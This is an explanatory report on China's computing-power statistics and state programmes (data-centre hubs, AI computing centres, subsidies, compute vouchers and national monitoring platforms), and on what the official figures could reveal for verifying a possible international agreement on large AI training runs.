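# China's state computing programmes and official computing-power statistics

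## What China is building and how computing power is measured

China has the world's second-largest computing capacity by its government's count, and the state is involved in building much of it. The central government has designated eight regions as hubs for data-centre construction. Local governments and state-owned firms invest in computing centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and some localities give companies vouchers that help pay for rented computing time. Government bodies in Beijing publish running totals of the resulting capacity. AI computing capacity stood at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier, according to an industry ministry official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

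An exaflop is a unit of computing speed, but the same data centre can be rated at 1 exaflop or 15, depending on the kind of arithmetic being counted.

### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits a large body of examples. One complete job of this kind is called a training run, and it can take weeks or months. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Ordinary processors do this too slowly, so developers use chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, which carry out thousands of these operations at once. Chinese sources usually call accelerators "cards", after the boards they are mounted on.

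Training a large model on one accelerator would take centuries, so developers split the work across many. Each accelerator handles some of the training examples or part of the model, and at every step the accelerators exchange results before continuing. One slow link delays them all, so the network is almost as important as the chips. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for this exchange.

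Chinese planners classify clusters by size. A "ten-thousand-card" or "hundred-thousand-card" cluster joins that many AI accelerators together, a scale that developers use to train large models, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. The Sugon 8000, a machine of the larger size, can hold more than 100,000 domestic cards. In Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026), the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua says such a system is hard to build because it needs fast connections, storage that can keep up, liquid cooling, scheduling, and stability over long periods. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each at the end of June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). This figure counts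 sites, and the accelerators at a site may not all belong to one cluster.

### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind described above. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it needs (FLOP), and the capacity of a data centre is the number it can do each second (FLOPS). People often confuse the two abbreviations. The difference is like that between distance and speed, so a slow cluster can finish a large run if it has enough time.

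Official Chinese figures give computing power as a rate, in operations per second. One exaflop (EFLOPS) is one quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops (PFLOPS). The industry ministry tends to publish in EFLOPS and the National Data Administration in PFLOPS, so the same quantity may appear as 2,450 EFLOPS or 2.45 million PFLOPS.

Computing-power figures also depend on numerical precision. Computers can store a number in 32 bits (FP32) or 16 bits (FP16). Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and AI training tolerates the lost precision, so developers do most training in 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about 67 trillion in standard FP32. An exaflop therefore requires about 1,000 H100s if measured in FP16 and about 15,000 if measured in FP32.

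The official total now appears to be in FP16, though announcements often omit the label. DoNews' *我国智算总规模达245万PFLOPS，超八成集中于国家枢纽* (2026) gives a figure of 2.45 million PFLOPS in FP16 for the end of July, but it is a news flash labelled as written by an AI model, so it is weak evidence on its own. The size of the total also suggests FP16, because in FP32 the September total would equal about 39 million H100s, which is implausible.

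All these speeds are rated speeds, the maximum in the manufacturer's specification. The 989 trillion above is Nvidia's figure for ordinary "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The achieved speed is the rate at which a cluster does useful arithmetic on a real job. A well-run training job commonly achieves roughly 30 to 50 percent of the rated speed, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and hardware failures interrupt long runs. A cluster also loses output when it has no customers. If it achieves 40 percent of its rated speed on a job but has customers for only half the year, it averages 20 percent over that year.

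To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion floating-point operations per second, so one EFLOPS, or a million trillion operations per second, equals about 1,000 H100e.

| Quantity | Rated speed (dense FP16) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 10,000 H100s | 9.9 EFLOPS | 10,000 |
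| China's official AI total, September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | about 2.6 million |
| China's target for 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS | about 9.9 million |

The last two rows assume that the ministry adds up dense FP16 ratings. The total includes slower and older chips of many makes, so the rows do not mean that China owns 2.6 million H100s. The conversion also ignores memory and networking, so two clusters with the same H100e count may differ a good deal in the models they can train.

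With these units, one can estimate how long a cluster needs for a training run. If the 10,000 H100s in the table achieve 40 percent of their rating, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, they complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### General-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity

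Chinese planners classify computing capacity by the work it does. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, calls for coordinated growth of general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. General-purpose capacity consists of the ordinary servers that run websites, databases and payment systems. Intelligent computing power is the official term for capacity on chips designed for AI. Supercomputers run scientific simulations, such as weather models, which often need 64-bit numbers. The categories can overlap. For example, the Sugon 8000 does both high-precision scientific work and model training, so it could be counted as either supercomputing or intelligent computing.

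On 10 November 2026 the National Data Administration put China's total computing power at 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, according to Jiemian News' *我国算力总规模已达到310万PFLOPS，位居世界第二* (2026). This is newer and larger than the 2,592 EFLOPS for September, but it covers all computing power, while the September figure covers only AI chips. The Russian agency Interfax gives both figures in *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. If they are comparable, AI chips account for about 84 percent of the total. They may well not be, because Jiemian News gives neither the cut-off date nor the numerical precision for the 3.1 million, and adding 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit speeds means little unless they are first converted to a common basis.

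### Who does what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning body, has the most influence over where large data centres are built. It led the designation of the hubs for East Data, West Computing, a programme that steers data-centre work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and power.

The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in 2023, answers to the NDRC. Its main task in computing is the national computing network, a planned system that links data centres so that a central platform can monitor their capacity and assign them jobs. Such a network moves data and tasks, while the computing stays where the chips are, as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) points out. The NDA also issues a yearly report on digital development with its own capacity totals. Foreign outlets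 sometimes confuse the NDA with its parent body. For example, ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* attributes the end-July figure to the NDRC, while DoNews attributes it to the NDA.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecommunications industry, writes its five-year plan and publishes the AI total quoted at the start. Its partners in the 2023 action plan included the cyberspace regulator, the central bank and the commission that supervises centrally owned state firms, but not the NDRC or the NDA. MIIT also has a networking project, the "computing internet", which Han Xia, an official of one of its committees, described in UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展*. This project and the national network overlap in policy documents. *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting public computing resources, cites both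 an NDRC document on the national network and MIIT's 2023 plan as its basis.

MIIT's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does much of the technical work of measuring computing power. It works on standards and publishes indices, including a composite index that the 2023 action plan commits the ministries to continue.

Provincial and city governments approve projects, help pay for them and hand out vouchers. The state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) build and run many of the sites. China Mobile has a large data centre at Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu. People's Daily reports that China Mobile's Hubei subsidiary has 27 municipal data centres and 42 computing nodes in service or under construction.

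Under this division of labour, no single office is responsible for counting computing power. MIIT and the NDA publish figures on different dates, in different units and sometimes for different categories.

### The latest total and the 2030 target

As of 24 November 2026, MIIT's latest total for AI computing power was the end-September figure, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026).

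China's computing-power target comes from MIIT's 2026–2030 plan for the information and communications industry, published in September 2026. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) gives figures of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power by 2030 and 3.8 trillion yuan (about 560 billion US dollars at Xinhua's exchange rate) of cumulative investment in information infrastructure, the two numbers that most reports repeat.

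The 3.8 trillion yuan is an indicator of expected investment in information infrastructure, whoever makes it. This includes mobile base stations and fibre networks, so the figure is not a budget for AI data centres. It is only slightly higher than the 3.7 trillion yuan listed under 2025 in the plan's table of indicators, which is apparently the total for the previous five years (*信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, 2026). If AI capacity is to grow sixfold on almost the same overall investment, money has to shift from other networks to computing, or each yuan has to buy much more computing than before, and probably both will happen.

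The capacity target is very large but rather cautious compared with recent growth. Capacity rose from the plan's baseline of 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 2,592 by the end of September 2026. To reach 9,800 by the end of 2030, China must add about 1,700 a year, compared with roughly 1,540 in the twelve months to September. That is annual growth of about 37 percent, down from 146 percent. Chips are the obvious constraint. Lianhe Zaobao cites Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, who expects that demand for domestic AI servers may exceed supply during the plan period.

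Most of this capacity is meant for inference, the running of finished models for their users, rather than training. Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of a research institute for the information industry, expects inference to use 85 percent of China's intelligent computing in 2030, according to Interfax. Many accelerators can do both, though, so a site intended for inference may also be able to train models.

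### Why the figures matter outside China

One proposal for reducing the risks of advanced AI is an international agreement to limit large training runs, or at least to require states to report them. The agreement would set a threshold in FLOP, and any unreported run above it would be an undeclared training run. Because no government can directly observe another country's FLOP totals, each party would also have to declare its capacity, meaning the hardware it has that could carry out a large run.

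A useful declaration would be much more detailed than a national total. It would give the location, owner, number and type of accelerators, and the network joining them for each site above a minimum size, and would be updated as chips are installed or retired. Other parties could compare the entries with satellite images, chip sales and electricity use, and could ask to inspect a site. States already make similar declarations of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. No agreement requiring such declarations for AI is in force, and no treaty requires China to publish any of its computing figures.

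The published total could serve as little more than a first check on a declaration, since a large gap between the two would need explaining. One percent of 2,592 EFLOPS is about 26 EFLOPS, or 26,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of its rating, would complete about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, nine times the European threshold. A national total accurate to within one percent, which is more accurate than most economic statistics, could therefore omit a cluster big enough for a very large run. The total matters less than whether someone in the Chinese state holds the site-by-site record behind it, and how good that record is.

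Observers lean towards three views of China's computing programmes and the official figures. Some think central monitoring already gives the state a usable record, because a national platform now receives reports on much of the country's AI capacity. Others suspect that the figures record construction more than usable capacity, and ServerNews supports this view with its report of data centres that stand idle and struggle to find buyers. A third view is that the programmes leave room for hidden capacity. Chen's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* relays a South China Morning Post report in which some experts speculate about a "dark pool" of Chinese computing power.

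## How the state funds and allocates computing capacity

Companies provide most of the funding for China's data centres. Many of these companies are state-owned, so it is hard to say how much of the country's computing capacity is public.

### East Data, West Computing

The programme began with a plan that the NDRC and three other central bodies issued in May 2021, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. It named eight regions as hubs. Four of them, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, have cheap power but few large users. Customers are concentrated in the other four: the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing.

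The NDRC approved four hubs in December 2021 and four more in February 2022, according to *China’s Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters* (Smolaks, 2022). The first four were in regions with cheap power. The NDRC approved the other four in separate statements, as the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2022) reported. The Chinese government then declared the national layout complete, with plans for ten data-centre clusters inside the eight hubs.

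A data-centre cluster in this programme is a zone where many companies build data centres, not a group of accelerators on one network. The 2021 plan allowed up to two clusters in a hub that crosses provincial borders and one in a hub within a single province. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) lists 13 clusters, apparently because it separates some places that the approvals grouped together, such as Horinger and Jining in Inner Mongolia.

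The case for moving data centres west is mostly about land and electricity. An NDRC official quoted in Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* said large-scale data-centre development in the east was unsustainable because both were running short. About 80 percent of the data centres in use were still in or near the big, mostly eastern cities in 2023, according to the news site Huanqiu in *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关*. A China Mobile manager told the state broadcaster CCTV in June 2026 that computing centres pay 0.76 to 0.80 yuan per kilowatt-hour around Beijing and Shanghai but about 0.33 yuan in Inner Mongolia, Global Times reported. A 100-megawatt site running all year would save roughly 400 million yuan there.

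The western hubs are too far from many users for some kinds of work. The 2021 plan gave them jobs that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup. It listed AI inference among the jobs that need a data centre within 20 milliseconds of the user, and kept high-frequency trading and similar work inside cities, within 10 milliseconds. By January 2024 the planners had changed their minds about AI. In an interview published as *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, an NDA official named both AI training and inference as work that can move west. This makes sense for training, because no user is waiting for an answer.

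#### How the planners enforce the layout

The 2021 plan contains no budget. The central government exerts influence mainly through energy quotas, the allotments of energy use that large data centres need before they can go ahead. A local government draws up a plan for its data-centre cluster, covering location, size, network and energy use, and sends it to the four central bodies. They assess the plan, then help to find energy quotas for eligible projects inside the zone.

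The rules have since become stricter. Under *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 national plan, new large data centres should go to the designated zones first. Cities where existing centres have filled fewer than half of their racks after a year or more should in principle not plan new large ones. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported, in an article summarised by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the NDRC had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for projects that use Huawei chips in one of the eight hubs. If the report is right, by late 2024 the planners were using a siting rule to promote domestic chips.

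Provinces add their own conditions. Inner Mongolia's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) directs new data centres of 3,000 standard racks or more to the Horinger zone and withholds the province's support policies from projects elsewhere. Data centres in the zone can get low-cost electricity, at least 80 percent of it from renewable sources. An AI centre that costs at least 10 billion yuan and exceeds 10,000 PFLOPS can also receive an allotment of new renewable generation once it is running. If the province counts in FP16, that threshold is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the largest benefits go to sites big enough to be significant for AI training.

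In December 2023 the planners set a target for the hubs to hold more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, announced in August 2025 that the hubs had passed 60 percent, China Daily (2025) reported. This is limited evidence of a move west, because a new data centre near Shanghai or Guangzhou also counts towards the 60 percent if it lies within a hub.

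Western China has gained a good deal of computing capacity. Inner Mongolia had 297,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing power in May 2026, which Global Times put at about one-seventh of the national total.

#### Who builds in a hub, and with what money

In June 2022 the programme was still at an early stage in Qingyang, the Gansu city with the China Mobile data centre. China Mobile was laying foundations for a 214 million yuan project, and China Telecom had just broken ground on a 447 million yuan first phase. Seven projects, including these two, had started in the city that half-year, with a combined budget of 1.976 billion yuan, according to the China Securities Journal article *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (2022). Some companies had started building in the west long before the programme existed. China Telecom was building its data-centre park in Guizhou in 2013, and its own account, *东数西算加快云网与数据融合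 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), notes that the layout it adopted in 2020 closely matches the later hubs. So some of the investment that officials credit to the programme might have happened anyway.

The most quoted spending figures come from a speech by Liu in August 2024. According to Xinhua's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024), China had "directly invested" more than 43.5 billion yuan (6.1 billion US dollars) in building the hubs by the end of June 2024, and their construction had driven total investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The hubs had more than 1.95 million racks at that point.

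Liu did not define "directly" when giving these figures. Che's *China invests US$6.1 billion in data centre infrastructure amid surge in demand* treats the 43.5 billion as direct investment by the Chinese government. Digi.no's *Kina investerer massivt i datasentre*, which draws on Reuters, also describes it as state funding, with private investment bringing the total to over 200 billion. But "directly" could instead refer to money spent on the hub projects themselves, whoever provided it. The larger figure would then add power lines, server factories and other investment that the projects attracted. The NDRC official quoted by Yicai Global in 2022 similarly spoke of hubs driving "upstream and downstream investment". This reading fits the wording better, and present evidence does not justify citing the 43.5 billion as government spending.

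In April 2022 Sun Wei of the NDRC told reporters that 25 projects begun that year had already spurred more than 190 billion yuan of investment, and that the total would exceed 3 trillion by the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global. Liu's figure for mid-2024 was 200 billion, an increase too small to be believable if both were measuring the same thing. Sun was probably counting the full planned cost of projects that had barely started, and Liu the money already spent. Either way, the mid-2024 figure was far below the 3 trillion forecast for the end of 2025.

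The central government does not seem to have provided most of the money, although an analyst in Global Times' *A believed $63b investment predicted after China approves 10 national-data center clusters* expected in 2022 that it would, possibly through debt. The NDA official interviewed in January 2024 described a system of government guidance and market operation, and the early builders in Qingyang included the telecom operators. According to CAICT, China Mobile alone reported 37.1 billion yuan of capital spending on its computing network in 2024, which is not far below the "direct" figure for all eight hubs over more than two years.

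### Intelligent computing centres

*名词解释*, an official glossary from Beijing's city government, defines an intelligent computing centre as one that uses servers built around graphics processors and similar chips, regardless of ownership. The definition covers both Alibaba's data centres and a county government's room of rented servers.

The business magazine Caijing estimated in November 2024 who was paying for these centres, and ChinaTalk translated its figures.

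| Investor | Amount for 2024 (yuan) | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | over 130 billion | All capital spending, projected from the first half of the year |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5 billion | Planned spending on computing |
| Local governments and state-owned firms | at least 27.5 billion | At least 30 tenders, January to mid-October |

These add up to 242 billion yuan, of which the three private companies account for about 54 percent, the telecom operators 35 percent and the local projects 11 percent. The percentages are rough because the rows measure different things and each has gaps. Caijing had no figures for China Unicom, or for Huawei and ByteDance, which do not publish their spending. It called its count of local projects very incomplete.

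Later company reports suggest that the private share was larger than Caijing's projections implied. Tencent's capital spending for 2024 was 76.7 billion yuan, according to CAICT, more than half of what Caijing had projected for all three technology companies. China Mobile's computing investment was 37.1 billion yuan, well below the 47.5 billion in Caijing's table, although the two figures may be based on different definitions. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend another 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

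The state owns only part of China's AI computing power, and that part is divided among many state-owned bodies, from the telecom operators down to county firms. Officials in Beijing may be able to press Alibaba or Tencent for capacity, but those companies bought their machines for their own models and cloud customers.

#### From tender to operation

A local computing centre usually starts with a tender from the city or one of its firms, and contractors bid to build and equip it. Wang Wei, chief technology officer of the cloud-software company ZStack, told Chinese journalists that building a centre used to be enough. After complaints about idle centres, local governments began to ask for more than construction. A tender in Dezhou, in Shandong province, for a project worth about 200 million yuan makes one contractor responsible for design, construction, procurement and operation. The contractor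 must run the centre for at least five years and earn a minimum income from selling computing power each year, according to ChinaTalk.

The telecom operators buy on a much larger scale. China Mobile published two tenders for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, or between 36,000 and 74,000 accelerators at four to eight per server. The winning bidders were Ascend dealers such as Kunlun and Powerleader, so Huawei may not be named as the contractor even when it makes the chips.

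Facilities called computing "centres" vary widely in capacity, as two in Zhejiang province show. In Longyou county, a county-owned firm launched a public AI computing centre in 2024. It offers a little over 100 PFLOPS, about 100 H100-equivalents in FP16, and draws on sites in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Guangdong and Zhejiang. CAICT praises this as a way for a small county to enter the business without the risk of building a large data centre. In Pinghu city, the data-centre company Range has installed 49,000 PFLOPS, with five groups of at least 10,000 accelerators each. Its customers include Alibaba Cloud and the model developer Zhipu. Range's site has nearly 500 times the capacity of Longyou's, and about 6 percent of the 780,000 PFLOPS that Liu gave as China's total in August 2025.

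#### Subsidies for builders

Some districts pay part of the construction cost. Qianhai, a business district of Shenzhen, published its rates in the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024). A company that invests at least 100 million yuan in an AI computing centre or a platform for scheduling such centres can claim 5 percent of what it actually invested in the previous year, up to a total of 20 million yuan per platform. The company must do real business in Qianhai and stay off three official blacklists until a public notice period ends. It cannot receive similar subsidies from neighbouring districts for the same thing. The measures took effect in January 2024 and run for three years.

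The subsidy reaches its cap of 20 million yuan at an investment of 400 million yuan, so a company that invests 10 billion yuan gets back only 0.2 percent. Subsidies like this may influence which district a company chooses, but they can hardly determine whether it builds a very large cluster.

#### Domestic chips and cheaper power

In late 2025 the central government banned foreign AI chips from new data-centre projects that have received any state funds, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). The ban would affect much of the private sector if officials interpret "any" to include subsidies as small as Qianhai's. If they mean only public investment, it would mainly affect local governments and state-owned firms, many of which were already buying Huawei chips. ChinaTalk cites articles suggesting that China Mobile used domestic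 chips for 85 percent of the computing infrastructure it built in 2024.

Alongside the ban, local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use domestic chips, Semafor reported, citing the Financial Times. The cuts compensate for the extra electricity that Chinese accelerators need to do the same work as Nvidia's.

It is unclear how these discounts fit with national policy. ChinaTalk noted that the 2024 national data-centre plan proposed abolishing local electricity discounts for heavy users, yet a year later local governments were giving large ones. Beijing may have made an exception for domestic chips, or let local governments make one. Either way, estimating a site's computing power from its electricity bill now requires knowing which chips it uses and what discount it gets.

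### Compute vouchers

A compute voucher pays for the use of existing capacity. The NDRC included vouchers in the central government's December 2023 guidance on East Data, West Computing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Cities and provinces design and fund the schemes, and at least 17 cities had one by August 2024. Typical vouchers were worth 140,000 to 280,000 US dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models*, which cites the Financial Times. Zhejiang's ceiling is much higher, at 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars).

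A start-up in Zhejiang that wants to train a model for reading medical scans would apply to the local authority for a computing voucher and show that it belongs to an eligible group. (Chengdu, for example, has separate support for research institutions, for large-model and data work, and for highly qualified specialists, according to CAICT.) If the authority approves, the start-up rents accelerators from a data centre, and the voucher covers part of the bill, up to a set limit. The authority can refund the start-up afterwards, or the data centre can deduct the voucher from its invoice and claim the money from the authority.

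The government sometimes shares the cost of the discount with suppliers. In Pinghu, the local government pays a reward, the computing centre reduces its price and the service provider lowers its fee, so the customer sees a single lower price. Vouchers are separate from the 40 to 50 percent price cuts that Tom's Hardware describes for AI companies at government-run data centres, which have their own strict eligibility rules.

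A voucher worth 200,000 dollars pays for 100,000 hours on an H100 chip, assuming a rent of 2 dollars per hour. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, they complete about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, one-seventieth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Zhejiang's maximum voucher buys about 8 × 10²³ operations, and a start-up that adds an equal amount of its own money reaches about one-sixth of the threshold. A company could in principle collect vouchers from several cities, but it would need more than a dozen at Zhejiang's maximum to cover a run of 10²⁵ operations, and most cities offer far less.

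The Foreign Policy Research Institute also concludes, without giving a calculation, that vouchers help small firms train specialised models or run existing ones but do not cover the cost of large general-purpose models. Vouchers also do not add to the number of accelerators available. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told the Financial Times that a voucher lowers the cost barrier but "will not help with the scarcity of the resources".

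Vouchers leave a record of computing use. An authority that pays part of a bill can ask to see the bill, which would show the customer, the data centre and perhaps the number of hours. These records are poorly suited to tracking large training runs, because a company like Alibaba that trains a model in its own data centre has no rent to reclaim.

Newer programmes have moved away from raw computing time. From 2024 many cities and provinces also issued model vouchers, which subsidise access to a finished AI model or a licence for one. The vouchers cover only foundation models registered with the cyberspace regulator. They mostly support inference, and city officials who process them learn which model a firm uses but little about the chips it runs on.

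Chongqing is trying to secure computing capacity itself, which is a different approach from refunding start-ups' computing bills. Its June 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, supports companies that take part in a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and calls for a cluster of at least 10,000 accelerators. The city wants to be able to schedule 100,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity by 2027, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s if the target is measured in FP16. It also wants more than 10,000 firms to use computing power.

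### What the authorities publish

China publishes a good deal about these programmes, but in fragments. Readers can often find a project's price or a subsidy's rules, but the number of accelerators at a site and the names of their users are much harder to find.

| Instrument | Usually available | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| East Data, West Computing | National totals for investment and racks; zones and siting rules; some local project lists | Who paid the 43.5 billion yuan; spending by project; accelerators at each site |
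| Intelligent computing centres | Tender prices, winning bidders and some chip types; capital spending of listed companies | Spending by unlisted companies; accelerators in service; customers |
| Compute vouchers | Eligibility rules and ceilings; applicants, where the rules require public notice | Money paid out nationally; hours rented; chips used |

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) published a list of the data-centre projects that had passed its review, with the company, address, number of racks and electrical capacity of each. One entry is a China Unicom data centre in the Lingang district with 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts of capacity. An outsider could find the building on a satellite image. The list comes close to a useful declaration, but it does not include chips, and 18 megawatts could power either more than 10,000 H100s or a hall of ordinary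 web servers.

Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, published its three-year plan for developing the computing economy, *渝中区算力经济发展三年行动计划（2025—2027年）*, with a note that officials had deleted parts before publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deleted passages concern military sites, the district's budget or something else.

Officials in Beijing may not have complete data on the country's computing capacity. CAICT, which helps the ministry with its measurements, acknowledged in September 2025 that government statistics had struggled to keep up with growth in computing power and that officials had long lacked a clear baseline. It credits the China Computing Power Platform, a national register of computing facilities, with improving the record. An industry insider quoted by ChinaTalk said "We didn't even know there were so many GPUs in the country" after local governments had begun looking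 for cloud companies to rent their idle machines.

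## The view that central monitoring gives the state a usable record

Officials at the industry ministry (MIIT), its research academy (CAICT) and the National Data Administration (NDA) argue that the state can now see most of the country's computing capacity, or soon will be able to. Their platforms register data centres, collect data on how busy the centres are and list what they have for sale. The officials have domestic management in mind. It is an inference, which needs separate support, that such a record would also help China declare its capacity under an international agreement.

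### Why officials want the record

Xinhua says MIIT's monitoring was meant to solve scattered capacity, outdated monitoring and weak coordination between regions, besides the poor records that CAICT has acknowledged. People's Daily reported that Gao Wen, head of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compared the planned network to an electricity grid, in which a power plant sells its surplus to places that are short of power. A computing network can share spare capacity this way only if someone knows which machines are free.

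Deng Qing, who works on the network at Pengcheng Laboratory, told People's Daily that chips differ so much that operators need live data on location, workload and utilisation before they can assign jobs. On a tour of computing sites in May 2026, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang similarly called for better monitoring and dispatch to bring scattered resources into use, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

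This commercial motive is a good reason to take the record seriously. If a dispatcher sends a job to accelerators that are busy or do not exist, both the dispatcher and the customer will find out the same day, whereas errors in a statistic compiled for a speech can go unnoticed for years.

MIIT and the NDA have built separate systems.

| System | Responsible body | Function | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
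| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Registers data centres, gathers monitoring data, runs an online marketplace | Platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, September 2026 |
| Interconnection nodes | MIIT and its local offices | Give capacity a common identifier and match it with users | One national node; 17 approved regional nodes |
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform | NDA | Shows capacity and load; assigns some jobs | 1,450 EFLOPS monitored, August 2026 |

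Local officials sometimes deal with both bodies' systems at once. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and its communications administration jointly issued a call for partners, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, covering the city's monitoring and scheduling platform and its interconnection platform.

### How a data centre joins the network

Operators first enter their sites in a register. MIIT ordered a survey of computing resources in 2024, and 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, passed the order on to local companies. Its notice, dated 6 January 2025, required each operator to list every centre larger than 100 standard racks on the China Computing Power Platform by 13 January. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough to run about 200 H100s and their servers. Any cluster big enough for a large training run would be far above that threshold.

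A data centre that wants to sell capacity through the network has more to do. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official plan for the interconnection nodes, gives the procedure:

1. The supplier registers with the service centre of a regional node, which verifies its identity.
2. The node gives the capacity a unique identifier, and the national node puts it on file. The identifier encodes the owner, industry, location, type and specification, under the rules in *算力互联互通行动计划*.
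3. The node connects to the data centre through a standard interface. The capacity then appears in the regional pool, which the national node can also see.
4. A user asks the service centre for computing time, and the node's software searches for suitable capacity and a network route. A company qualified to resell or dispatch computing, such as a cloud provider or telecom operator, handles the job.
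5. The node collects data from the suppliers, platforms, dispatchers and applications and reports it to the national node.

Regional nodes serve a territory, and industry nodes serve a sector. In a regional node, companies build the marketplace under official direction, while the local communications administration builds the identifier and monitoring systems. The regulator therefore keeps its own record of the trade. Companies also build the industry nodes, which have no monitoring system of their own and must connect to a regional node.

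Suppliers in Shanghai apply to join. They promise to connect to the platforms, report the type and scale of their capacity, and provide a stable service, in principle for at least a year. The notice offers them customers and sets no penalty for companies that stay out.

The interconnection plan also covers only "public" computing power. This apparently means capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it, because one target for 2026 is to connect the "public" resources of leading computing companies. If so, the plan covers the machines that Alibaba rents out through its cloud, but not a cluster it reserves for its own models. The target for 2028 is to connect most of the country's public capacity, so even if the plan stays on schedule, the network would leave out many of the machines most important for large training runs. Those machines should still appear in the MIIT register, because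 the Shanghai notice doesn't exempt them.

### Counted, monitored and schedulable capacity

Counted capacity is everything in the official total. Monitored capacity also reports its status to a central platform, and schedulable capacity can take jobs from that platform as well. The NDA's annual report for 2025, summarised by Global Times (2026), gives a figure for each, though the figure for monitored capacity is a number of facilities. CGTN (2026) published figures for March, and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports July figures from an NDA statement.

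| Date | Counted | Monitored | Schedulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1,129 facilities | 110 EFLOPS (7%) |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 EFLOPS | 1,370 EFLOPS (73%) | No figure |
| End of July 2026 | 2,450 EFLOPS | 1,450 EFLOPS (59%) | No figure |

The monitored share fell by about 14 percentage points in four months. The official total grew by 570 EFLOPS while monitored capacity grew by only 80, so unmonitored capacity roughly doubled, from 510 to 1,000 EFLOPS, the equivalent of about a million H100s. The drop in share may be slightly larger than the table shows, because 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) gives 1,450 EFLOPS as the monitored capacity on 28 August, a month after the date of the official total.

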